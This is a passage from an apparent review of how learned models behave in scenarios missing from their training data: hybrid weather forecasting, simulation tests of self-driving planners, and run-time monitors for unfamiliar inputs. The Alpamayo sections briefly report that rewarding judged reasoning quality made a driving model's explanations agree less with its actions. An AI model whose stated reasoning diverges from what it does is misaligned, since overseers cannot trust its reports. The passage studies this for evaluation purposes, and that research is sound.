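A second limit is that the learned models also rely on physics-based modelling. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi contain no equations of atmospheric motion, but they were trained on ERA5, in which a physics-based model filled the gaps between measurements. They also start each forecast from an analysis, which depends on such a model. They have thus learned a good deal of physics from simulated examples, so when one of them outperforms a physics-based model, it does so with the help of physical knowledge.

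Physics-based models use approximate formulas for clouds and other processes too small for their grids, so they do not rest on physical laws alone. A cleaner comparison needs learned models that train on raw measurements and start their forecasts from them. Wessel and colleagues note that models forecasting directly from observations have begun to appear.

### A physics-based model with learned guidance

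Hybrid weather models combine the two approaches on purpose. Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, describe one that ECMWF built by pulling its physics-based model gently towards a learned forecast. At every time step, the program adds a correction to the rate of change of temperature and of the air's rotation:

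correction = −(physics value − learned value) / 12 hours.

At full strength, this correction reduces a 2 °C gap between the two forecasts to about 0.7 °C after 12 hours, if the physics alone would leave the gap unchanged. The program applies it only to patterns wider than about 2,000 km, so the learned forecast guides the large-scale flow that steers storms, while the equations produce the sharp winds and heavy rain inside them.

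In tests from June 2024 to February 2026, the hybrid's forecasts stayed as accurate as the purely physics-based ones for up to 1.5 days longer in the tropics and 12–18 hours longer elsewhere. It predicted cyclone tracks better without forecasting weaker storms, and its forecasts of extreme weather near the ground were at least as good as the physics-based ones. The paper uses a single storm as an illustration, Storm Amy, which hit Scotland in October 2025. A purely learned forecast made almost five days earlier understated the strongest winds, and the hybrid was the closest of three forecasts to what happened.

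*Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble version did about as well. Its forecasts of surface temperature and wind improved by up to 15% when measured against ECMWF's own analysis, but typically by only 1–3% when measured against weather station observations. This design seems promising for unprecedented storms because the equations determine their intensity, but neither paper evaluates record-breaking events separately.

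### NeuralGCM in unfamiliar conditions

NeuralGCM, from Google, is a more closely integrated hybrid that solves equations for the large-scale motion of the air and uses a neural network for the effects of smaller processes such as clouds. Wessel and colleagues tested its forecasts of 2020 temperatures about 1.5 km above sea level. It beat the physics-based ensemble at most levels of heat, but for records the difference was too small to rule out chance.

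Researchers have also tested NeuralGCM on the June 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, which was not in its training data. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) reports that the model predicted the extreme heat two, four and six days ahead. A forecast started ten days ahead followed the real weather until about the eighth day, then missed the heatwave.

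Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing NeuralGCM's capability to simulate future heatwaves*, also reproduced the event, but not with an ordinary forecast. In one version they pulled the model's winds towards the observed ones, and in another they ran 1,000 simulations and kept the 86 whose winds matched best. This shows that NeuralGCM can produce the right heat once it has the right winds, which is easier than predicting both. They then simulated the same heatwave in the climate of 2050. A physics-based model whose soil had also adjusted to the warmer climate predicted much more heat than NeuralGCM. NeuralGCM has no soil component, so it could represent only the land effects it had learned from today's weather.

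Models with built-in equations are not always more accurate than fully learned ones. Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator*, compared NeuralGCM with ACE2, which has no equations of motion, on regional temperature trends from 1981 to 2014. ACE2 matched the observed warming near the surface better, while NeuralGCM warmed the tropics and the southern mid-latitudes too much. Both underestimated the increase in extreme heat in the southwestern United States. Both models were trained on much of this period, and ACE2 also had the carbon dioxide concentration as an input, which NeuralGCM lacked, so the comparison provides little evidence about scenarios missing from the training data.

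*Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) tested NeuralGCM well outside its training data by warming the sea surface everywhere by up to 4 °C. In most regions, natural year-to-year variation rarely exceeds 2 °C. In 36-year runs, 2 °C of sea warming warmed the air near the surface by about 1.9 °C, close to what physics-based models would suggest. With 4 °C, the air warmed by only 3.0 °C, compared with 4.2 °C in the physics-based models. NeuralGCM also moved the southern jet stream towards the equator, while the physics-based models moved it towards the pole.

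Chen and colleagues expected NeuralGCM to miss some of the warming because it has no land feedbacks. They think its strong cooling high in the atmosphere is probably unphysical. In the training data, the upper atmosphere cooled while the surface warmed, mainly because of changes in carbon dioxide and ozone. NeuralGCM had neither as an input, so it appears to have learned this correlation and applied it to a warmer sea, which its equations of motion did not prevent.

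Nobody has measurements from a world with seas 4 °C warmer, so Chen and colleagues could test only for agreement with physics-based models. Those models also have errors. They overestimated the warming of the tropical upper atmosphere in Rucker and colleagues' comparison, and both NeuralGCM and ACE2 came closer to the observed trend.

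## Tests of driving systems in rare scenarios

Developers use recordings and simulators to test how driving systems handle near-collisions, because testing them on real roads would endanger people. A weather service can score its forecast of a record storm against the real event without adding any danger.

The simplest method is an *open-loop* test. A program replays a recording of a human driver, stops at some moment, and has the planner (the part of the system that chooses the car's path) propose a path for the next few seconds. The score usually depends on the distance between this path and the one the driver took. The proposal never moves the car, so the test can't show whether small errors build up. It also penalises a safe path that differs from the driver's.

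In a *closed-loop* test, the planner drives a simulated car, and each decision changes the situation it faces next. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow a simple model that reacts to the car. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that both options distort the traffic. Replayed vehicles ignore the car and are therefore too aggressive, while the reacting ones keep strictly to the centre of their lane and are too passive. Objects can also appear suddenly in front of the simulated car if it gets ahead of the recorded one.

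A company with a large fleet can search its recordings for rare events. These events are real, but they are limited to those the fleet has encountered and the search can find. Most tests on them are open-loop.

### Rules for what a detector may report

Some perception errors describe a scene that is logically impossible. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 logical requirements for the labels in a set of 22 driving videos. Each road user or traffic light is marked with a box and given some of 41 labels for what it is, what it is doing and where it is. One requirement is that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists others, such as that a motorbike cannot be a bus.

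The requirements allow only about 5 million of the roughly 2.2 trillion ways to assign the labels to a box. Six leading models of the time, trained without the requirements, broke at least one requirement in more than 90% of their predictions. All six sometimes reported a traffic light as both red and green.

The 90% figure probably overstates how absurd the models' predictions were. Two of the requirements are that every box must contain a road user or traffic light and that every road user must have a location. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly these two, and most predictions broke about two. Many violations may therefore have occurred because the model's confidence was too low to assign a label.

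Giunchiglia and colleagues applied the requirements as a penalty during training, as a correction to the output, and as both. The correction program searches for a permitted set of labels as close as possible to the model's own. One version changes as few labels as possible, and another gives priority to changing labels on which the model is unreliable. The table shows each method's accuracy score (out of 100), averaged over the six models, using the best of three versions of the penalty.

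| Method | Predictions that break a requirement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No requirements | Over 90% | 29.57 |
| Penalty in training | No significant reduction | 30.25 |
| Correction, fewest labels changed | None | 29.30 |
| Correction, weighted by reliability | None | 29.64 |
| Penalty and weighted correction | None | 30.35 |

Changes in conformity had little to do with changes in accuracy. The penalty made the models slightly more accurate but left nearly all the violations in place. The corrections cut violations from over 90% to zero but changed accuracy very little, and even the combined method improved accuracy by less than one point. These figures are for the best settings of each method, so they probably overstate its usual performance.

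ROAD-R has no separate results for rare scenes, and some of its requirements may not hold in them. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only requirements that were true of every box in the videos. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians often don't. But they kept the rule that anything crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist, which a loose horse would break. The correction program would then have to relabel the horse as a person or remove the label "crossing", which could be dangerous.

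### A rule-based planner on ordinary roads

Hand-written rules have done much better in planning. Dauner and colleagues compared planners on nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, using 1,118 scenes. One of the planners was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old. It keeps the car in the centre of its lane and sets the acceleration to

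d*v*/d*t* = *a* [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s*\*/*s*)²].

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead, *s*\* the gap it should keep, and *a* its maximum acceleration. The exponent δ controls how the acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed. On an empty road, the car speeds up until *v* reaches *v*₀. When the gap is too short, the last term dominates and the car brakes.

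Dauner and colleagues built a stronger planner, PDM-Closed, on this formula. It combines five target speeds with three sideways positions, simulates the resulting 15 paths for four seconds, and picks the one that scores best on safety, progress and comfort. If even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop. All scores in the table are out of 100.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, traffic reacts | Closed-loop, traffic replayed |
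|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 80 | 94 |

Even the old formula beat PlanCNN, the best learned planner, in closed-loop driving. PDM-Open, a small network that receives no information about other vehicles, scored best in open-loop tests, which measure how well a planner predicts what the human driver would do. When it had to drive, its errors accumulated and could take the car off the road. A good open-loop score is therefore weak evidence that a planner can drive.

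In the closed-loop tests, the human driver's path scored only 80 when traffic reacted, partly because the simulated car didn't follow it exactly. PDM-Closed had an advantage because it chose its paths using a score that closely resembles nuPlan's. Dauner and colleagues say they did not specifically test new towns or new types of scene.

### The same planner in unusual scenes

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, first searched nuPlan's own scenes for hard cases and found 51 in which the planner PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 28 of them, the simulation was at fault, such as when another car ran a red light. In 13, the planner made a basic mistake, such as getting stuck at a stop line.

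The interPlan benchmark has 80 scenes, made by altering recorded ones. Some add traffic cones, crashed cars, parked vehicles or pedestrians who step into the road, and others move the destination so that the car has to change lanes. There are ten scenes of each kind, and the planners had no such scenes in their training. A planner scores zero if it collides or gets stuck behind an obstacle.

Hallgarten and colleagues also built a hybrid planner. Once a second, a language model uses a description of the scene to select a manoeuvre from a list, such as "merge left" or "stop and wait". PDM-Closed then computes the path. DTPP, in the third column, tied for the highest overall score among the learned planners, whose scores ranged from 4 to 25.

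| Scenes | IDM | PDM-Closed | DTPP (learned) | Hybrid with Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nuPlan scenes | 77 | 92 | 73 | not reported |
| **All interPlan scenes** | **31** | **42** | **25** | **53** |
| Construction site | 0 | 18 | 18 | 27 |
| Accident site | 0 | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 66 | 48 | 44 | 48 |
| Squeezing past a parked vehicle | 0 | 74 | 10 | 93 |
| Overtaking through the oncoming lane | 0 | 9 | 0 | 28 |
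| Lane change, light traffic | 61 | 62 | 40 | 81 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | 61 | 62 | 36 | 48 |
| Lane change, heavy traffic | 61 | 62 | 34 | 80 |

The formula for IDM shows why it fails at an accident site. Suppose the car has stopped behind a wreck at exactly the desired gap. Then *v* is 0 and *s* equals *s*\*, so the acceleration is *a*(1 − 0 − 1) = 0, and the car waits for ever while obeying both IDM and the safe-distance rule. The formula has no term for whether the vehicle ahead will move again, because it describes how to follow traffic.

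More elaborate rules can fail in less obvious ways. PDM-Closed did worse than plain IDM with pedestrians because it compares speeds over only the next two seconds. In two scenes, a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that limit. In another, it swerved around the pedestrians at high speed instead of stopping. Its score of 62 for lane changes is also misleading, because the planner never reached the lane it needed and earned the points for driving safely and comfortably in the wrong one.

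The hybrid's 11-point gain over PDM-Closed is the best evidence in this test for combining learned and hand-written parts. Language models alone scored only 16 to 22. In the lane-change scenes, however, the hybrid reached the right lane 43% of the time and avoided collisions in 87% of cases, whereas PDM-Closed had no collisions. The hybrid's score also depended on its language model, falling to 48 with a larger Llama and to 40 with GPT-3.5, which is slightly below PDM-Closed alone. All three language models are old, so a current one might choose better. With only ten scenes of each kind, a single scene can change a score in the table by up to ten points.

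### Rewriting the rules

Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) write in *RAD-LAD* that many of these scenes were hard only because PDM-Closed could not change lanes. Their rule-based planner, RAD, also considers neighbouring lanes, including those for oncoming traffic, and searches for a new route at every step. When something blocks the road, it reduces the penalties for driving on the wrong side or outside the normal driving area. On interPlan, RAD did better than any earlier rule-based planner, and LAD, their planner based on a language model, did better than any earlier learned planner. They also combined the two.

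This is good evidence that engineers can repair a rule once they know where it fails. It is much weaker evidence about scenes that nobody has foreseen, because interPlan's eight kinds of scene were already public when Ghosh and colleagues wrote RAD. RAD also considers manoeuvres taken from human driving in the nuPlan data, so it isn't purely rule-based. Part of the improvement came from letting the car depart from the usual rules when following them would leave it stuck.

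### Rare events from Waymo's fleet

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has released a collection of rare scenes from real driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection's 4,021 recordings from eight cameras, which show events that make up less than 0.03% of driving. The scenes include a flock of birds on the road, a falling scooter and cyclists who lose control. In one trial of the method used to find such scenes, hand-written criteria and a language model reduced 6.4 million miles of driving to 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those.

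About half of the recordings are for training, so most of the test scenes are of kinds that are underrepresented in ordinary driving data but present in this set. The search criteria also rely heavily on labels that Waymo's own software gave the objects in each scene. The search could therefore miss events in which the software mislabeled objects, although the language model may recover some of them.

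The test is open-loop, because realistic simulation of all the cameras would need too much computing. To avoid penalising every path that differs from the driver's, expert raters score three possible paths per scene from 0 to 10. A planner's path earns

rating × 0.1^max(*r* − 1, 0),

where *r* is its distance from the rated path divided by a permitted distance. The program takes the best result over the three rated paths at three seconds and again at five seconds, and averages the two. At 40 km/h or more, the permitted sideways distance is 1.0 metre after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. A path that runs 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 gets 6.3 at the first check and 10 at the second, or about 8.2 overall.

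No path can score below 4. A path that leads to a collision may therefore get the same score as one that is merely far from anything the raters considered. A planner that scored 10 in two-thirds of scenes and 4 in the rest would average 8, close to the best published results, and nobody could tell from the average how dangerous the failures were.

The timing of the test may also make it easier. The raters choose a moment when the recorded car has already begun to respond, for example by braking. The planner receives the car's recent motion as an input, which could give it a hint about the right response. Xu and colleagues chose this timing to avoid a bias from the car's earlier motion.

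In Waymo's own trial, training on the rare scenes raised a simple model's score from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding more cameras brought it to 7.30, and sampling several answers brought it to 7.39. Training on the rare scenes thus helped about as much as each of the other changes, and all three gains were small.

### Planners that put their reasoning into words

*Vision-language-action models* take camera images and produce text and a path for the car. Their developers hope that general knowledge from language, such as what traffic cones are for, will help the models handle scenes that have few examples in the driving data.

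*DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on Waymo's scenes. The model first outputs a manoeuvre, such as "decelerate and turn right", and then plans a path. Training rewards the model when a program finds that the path matches the manoeuvre. The table gives the scores for the whole test and for the "Spotlight" scenes, which Waymo selected by hand as especially challenging.

| Planner | All test scenes | Spotlight scenes |
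|---|---|---|
| Path only | 7.741 | 7.094 |
| Manoeuvre, then path | 7.804 | 6.832 |
| The same, with earlier training on driving questions | 7.893 | 7.189 |
| The same, with rewards for good paths and matching manoeuvres | 8.060 | 7.251 |
| RAP (not a vision-language-action model) | 8.043 | 7.204 |

From the first row to the fourth, the average rose by 0.32 but the Spotlight score by only 0.16. Naming a manoeuvre without the other steps improved the average but made the planner worse in the hardest scenes. A larger version of DriveMA also had a better average (8.079) but a lower Spotlight score (7.169). Zheng and colleagues give no margins of error, so some of these differences may be due to chance. RAP's results are so close that the comparison provides little support for using language.

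More agreement between the model's words and actions did not reliably improve its driving in hard scenes. When Zheng and colleagues added a reward for matching manoeuvres to the reward for good paths, agreement rose from 88.5% to 98.8%, but the Spotlight score fell from 7.146 to 7.029. The score recovered only when they also rewarded the model for choosing the right manoeuvre. The reward for good paths was the raters' score, so part of the overall gain may come from training on that measure.

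*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a model trained to state the causes of a driving decision before planning a path, for example that it must yield because another car reached the junction first. The gain from this training was larger in hard scenes than in ordinary ones. The next table compares three versions of the model, all of the same size and all given the intended route. The error is the average distance, over about six seconds, between the human driver's path and the closest of six paths the model proposed.

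| Version | Ordinary scenes | Challenging scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 83.4 cm | 99.4 cm |
| Manoeuvre, then path | 82.1 cm | 92.8 cm |
| Causes, then path | 79.4 cm | 86.8 cm |
| **Reduction, first to third row** | **4.8%** | **12.7%** |

This pattern is consistent with knowledge compensating for missing examples. But about half of the improvement in challenging scenes came from naming the manoeuvre, which doesn't require explaining causes. The figures also count only the best of six predicted paths, and a car can follow just one. In a separate test, the path to which the model assigned the highest probability had an error of around two metres.

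NVIDIA's closed-loop test used 75 difficult 20-second scenes rebuilt from recordings, with the other road users replayed. With reasoning, the share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 17% (±3 points) to 11% (±2 points). Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% (±3 points) to 3% (±2 points), a difference that could easily be chance. The average distance between incidents, excluding close encounters that weren't the car's fault, was practically unchanged, at 0.86 km without reasoning and 0.87 km with it.

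A further experiment showed that a model's explanations can improve without its driving improving, so more sensible explanations are not a sound reason to trust it. When training rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, as judged by another AI model, the reasoning score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5. But the explanations matched the car's actions less often (53% instead of 62%), and the path error grew slightly. A reward for matching raised agreement to 85% and reduced the path error. Close encounters fell most, from 6.2% to 3.7%, when NVIDIA added a direct penalty for unsafe paths.

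### What a simulator leaves out

Developers can also generate dangerous traffic with a model learned from recordings. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) start with a network that predicts how the vehicles around a car will move. They train one or two of these vehicles as attackers to lower the score of the car's planner, which depends on progress and safety. They then freeze the attackers' behaviour and train the planner against it, limiting how far the planner can depart from its normal driving.

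To measure each attacker's contribution, the program replays the scene with that vehicle behaving normally. Suppose the planner scores 20 when cars A and B both attack, 60 when only A does, and 75 when only B does. A's contribution is then 75 − 20 = 55, and B's is 60 − 20 = 40. B does little harm alone but a lot together with A, perhaps by blocking the planner's escape lane. Nie and colleagues report competitive results on nuPlan and interPlan in both ordinary and rare scenes.

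This method can find combinations that no one has recorded or imagined. But the attackers can only choose from movements learned from driving logs, so they can cut in or block the road together but can't drop a mattress on it. Every simulator has some limit of this kind. In nuPlan and interPlan, the planner receives the exact position of every object, so the tests can't reveal failures caused by a detector missing a child. interPlan also includes only the kinds of scenarios its designers thought of, such as accident sites.

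A simulated test becomes circular when the planner and the simulator share assumptions. The planner PDM-Closed predicts the car's movements with the same equations and settings that the nuPlan simulator uses to move it. These equations assume that the tyres never slip. The planner and simulator would both be wrong in the same way about a real icy road, and the planner would still score highly in simulation.

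A failure in simulation is therefore usually more informative than a success, once someone has ruled out a fault in the simulator. PDM-Closed's drop in score from 92 to 42 revealed weaknesses that more than a thousand ordinary scenes had not. Even if the 80 interPlan scenes were a random sample, which they are not, a planner that passed them all could still fail in nearly 4% of scenes of the same kinds, by the rule of three. Simulation doesn't test hazards that nobody has put into it. Crash records of driverless fleets can include such hazards, but only after people on the road have faced them.

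## Tests of whether a model can recognise an unfamiliar case

People can safely use a model that fails in scenarios missing from its training data if a warning comes early enough and something safe can take over. A hospital could pass an unfamiliar scan to a radiologist, and a weather service could switch to a physics-based forecast. The warning usually comes from a *run-time monitor*, a program that checks inputs or outputs while the system is running.

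### Stated confidence

An image classifier gives a probability to each class it was trained on, and the simplest monitor raises an alarm when the highest probability is low. That probability measures how strongly the classifier favours one class over the others, not whether the image belongs to any of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs, which may label an aeroplane a dog with high probability if the aeroplane has some feature that separates dogs from cats.

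One study tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on images from outside those classes. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, monitors based on the classifiers' confidence also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average. The classifiers were unsure about familiar photographs that contain several objects, so a monitor would raise false alarms on these.

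Confidence also becomes less accurate when familiar objects look different. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, distorted test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A network that is 90% confident but right 80% of the time has a gap of 10 percentage points. The table gives, in percentage points, the median gap over the distorted sets and the gap that a quarter of them exceeded. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small images in ten classes.

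| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Single network, confidence corrected on familiar images | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Average of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

The correction worked well on undistorted images and mild distortions but much less well on strong ones. Good calibration on held-back data is therefore weak evidence of good calibration in a missing scenario. On a different task, predicting clicks on advertisements, the correction increased the median gap.

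### Disagreement between copies

Averaging several networks helps because networks trained from different random starting points tend to make different mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Disagreement among them can also trigger an alarm. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit, so the method is practical for many systems.

This monitor fails to flag any unfamiliar input on which the copies make the same mistake, as the storm networks trained without strong hurricanes did. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on sequences from those classes and 60 others. Averaging the copies' predictions worked better than the other methods, but fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

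More training data can make a model worse at recognising unfamiliar cases. Additional familiar examples determine the model's parameters more precisely, so plausible versions of the model differ less, even on inputs unlike any of the examples. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, which became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training set grew.

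### Distance from the training data

A network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, before it produces an answer. A monitor can store the typical features of each class and raise an alarm when a new image's features are far from all of them. The usual distance measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much each feature normally varies.

This monitor misses differences that the network had no reason to learn. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped. The monitor's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen familiar one, was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

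Irrelevant features also hide useful ones. Keeping only the most informative features improved the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but finding them required examples of the unfamiliar images. The best features for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image made other kinds harder to detect.

Developers can instead train a classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained one to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did badly on hamsters and mice.

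Li and colleagues conclude that using ordinary classifiers to detect unfamiliar inputs is fundamentally flawed. This seems too strong as practical advice, since a monitor that catches a third of unfamiliar cases is still useful if responding to its alarms takes little effort. Larger models also do better, though even the features of the largest model they tested did not fully separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

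### Rules and equations as monitors

A knowledge-based monitor looks for rule violations. *When Rule Violations Are Rare* (2026) distinguishes this from looking for statistical outliers. How unusual a photograph looks does not determine whether it breaks a rule.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) combines logical rules with a statistical monitor. One rule is that a stop sign must be a red octagon. Separate networks identify the sign, its colour and its shape, and a violation normally raises the alarm score by a weight learned from familiar data. The method then multiplies this score by one from the statistical monitor. Kirchheim and Ortmeier report that this significantly improved a wide range of existing monitors. The rules could flag a blue stop sign, but not a new kind of sign that no rule covers. They also depend on the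 colour and shape networks, which may fail in an unfamiliar scene.

A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, can do the checking without special training. In *LogicQA* (Kwon, Moon and colleagues, 2025), such a model answers a checklist of generated questions about a product, such as whether it has the right number of parts. It reached an AUROC of 87.6% on a public test of logical faults. This is a good result for factory inspection, where someone knows what a correct product looks like, but a road has no such specification. *OODBench* (2026) tests how well vision-language models perform on unfamiliar data, not whether they recognise that the data are unfamiliar.

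For physical predictions, the monitor can calculate how far an output violates the governing equation. *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (2026) describes a physics-informed network trained on the first second of a spring's motion. Over the next second, the network's prediction settled at a constant displacement, which is impossible for a stretched spring that is free to move. The violation grew by nearly three orders of magnitude, so even a crude threshold would have detected the failure.

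Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, tested this kind of monitor on networks that predict airflow around wing sections. The size of the physics violation identified the worst tenth of predictions with an AUROC of about 0.9. If an engineer can reject 10% of the predictions, choosing them by the violation alone achieved about 67% of the greatest possible reduction in error, and adding the disagreement between copies of the network raised this to about 91%. These figures don't show how well disagreement would do alone.

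The degree to which a prediction violated the equations was a useful warning but a poor measure of progress. When Jabbary and Ghanavati corrected a prediction in repeated steps, the error in one component of the air's velocity fell from 3.92 to 2.29, but the violation rose from 0.11 to 0.62. One reason is that the monitor uses a simplified version of the equations on a coarse grid, so even the reference solution violates them slightly. Jabbary and Ghanavati also prove that the monitor cannot detect some errors.

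### Comparing words with actions

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) studied a monitor for Alpamayo 1.5, which belongs to the same NVIDIA family as Alpamayo-R1. They manually examined 150 pairs, each made up of a description and a path. A third of the descriptions were unreliable, mostly because they referred to something absent from the scene or unsupported by the camera images. Descriptions of routine driving were the most reliable. For lane keeping, 61 of 75 were reliable, compared with only 16 of 42 for lane changes.

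Among the 100 reliable descriptions, 26 did not match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, at least when the description is reliable, but the car would have to determine whether it is reliable without a human annotator.

Yu and colleagues used other AI models to check automatically whether the description matched the path. A bend in the road can look like a lane change from the path's coordinates alone. Adding lane information from a map raised the F1 score from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, depending on the judging model. This is evidence that explicit knowledge can improve a monitor, but false alarms remained common.

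### Three monitors on the same runways

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of knowledge-based and statistical monitors, in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They trained a network to find the runway in computer-generated images of a landing and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. It made an error in 20.2% of the images.

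A knowledge-based monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the range specified for a normal approach. A statistical monitor rejected images with unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or edges. Another looked for unusual internal features in the network.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for position and angle | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
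| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal features | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The rules caught 23% of the errors, the most of any single monitor, but only because they rejected 20.5% of the images. This was hardly better than rejecting images at random, and image statistics did no better. The internal features caught 20% of the errors while rejecting only 11% of the images. Approaches from outside the specified range are apparently not much harder for this network, so correctly detecting that an aircraft was outside the range did little to help the pilot judge the prediction.

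Dario and colleagues then distorted the images. The position rules could not detect the distortion because the aircraft's recorded position had not changed. The other two monitors gave very different results, again per 100 images.

| Distortion | Errors made | Caught by image statistics | Correct results rejected | Caught by internal features | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
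| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

Monitoring image statistics caught every error under heavy noise, but only by rejecting every image. It missed most errors under frosted blur, presumably because the blur changed the measured properties less. Monitoring internal features gave the best warning on ordinary images but missed most errors under all three distortions. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

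### Why no monitor works for everything

Each monitor must rely on some assumption about unfamiliar cases, such as that they will look strange or break a rule. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a program that learns only from familiar examples and must classify new familiar inputs and flag all others. They ask whether its performance approaches the best possible as it receives more examples, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

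Fang and colleagues prove that no program can reliably recognise unfamiliar inputs without restrictions on what those inputs can be. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same, the best boundary between them depends on how common each kind is among the lookalikes, which can't be determined from the training data. Detection can be impossible even if the two kinds never overlap, because many boundaries fit the familiar examples equally well. It becomes possible under further conditions, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere.

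Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that this standard is too strict because it requires the same number of training examples to be enough for every possible situation. If the number can vary with the situation, detection becomes learnable in several cases where it was impossible under the stricter standard. This helps explain why monitors often work in practice, but a developer who doesn't know what the missing scenarios look like may not know whether there are enough examples.

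### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a single prediction into a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability. It requires no assumption about how the model works. Suppose a developer wants 90% coverage for predicted braking distances and has 99 measured stops that were not used in training. The developer calculates the model's error on each stop and sorts the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 3 metres, the range for every new prediction is that prediction ±3 metres.

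This works if the new stop is *exchangeable* with the 99 calibration stops, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, the range contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the accepted failure rate.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved how far coverage can fall when the new case comes from a different distribution. Let *d* be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For *n* independent calibration cases, all at the same distance *d* from the new one, their results give

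coverage ≥ 1 − α − (2*d* − *d*²) × *n*/(*n* + 1).

With 99 calibration stops and α = 0.1, the guarantee weakens as follows.

| Distance *d* | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 1 (no overlap) | None |

Actual coverage may be higher. Suppose the calibration stops were all on dry roads, and one new stop in ten is on ice, where the range always misses. The distance *d* is then 0.1, and coverage is 0.9 × 90% = 81%, not 71%. But coverage on ice is zero, and for a new stop known to be on ice, *d* is 1, so the formula gives no guarantee. Estimating *d* is also impractical without knowing the two distributions, according to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025).

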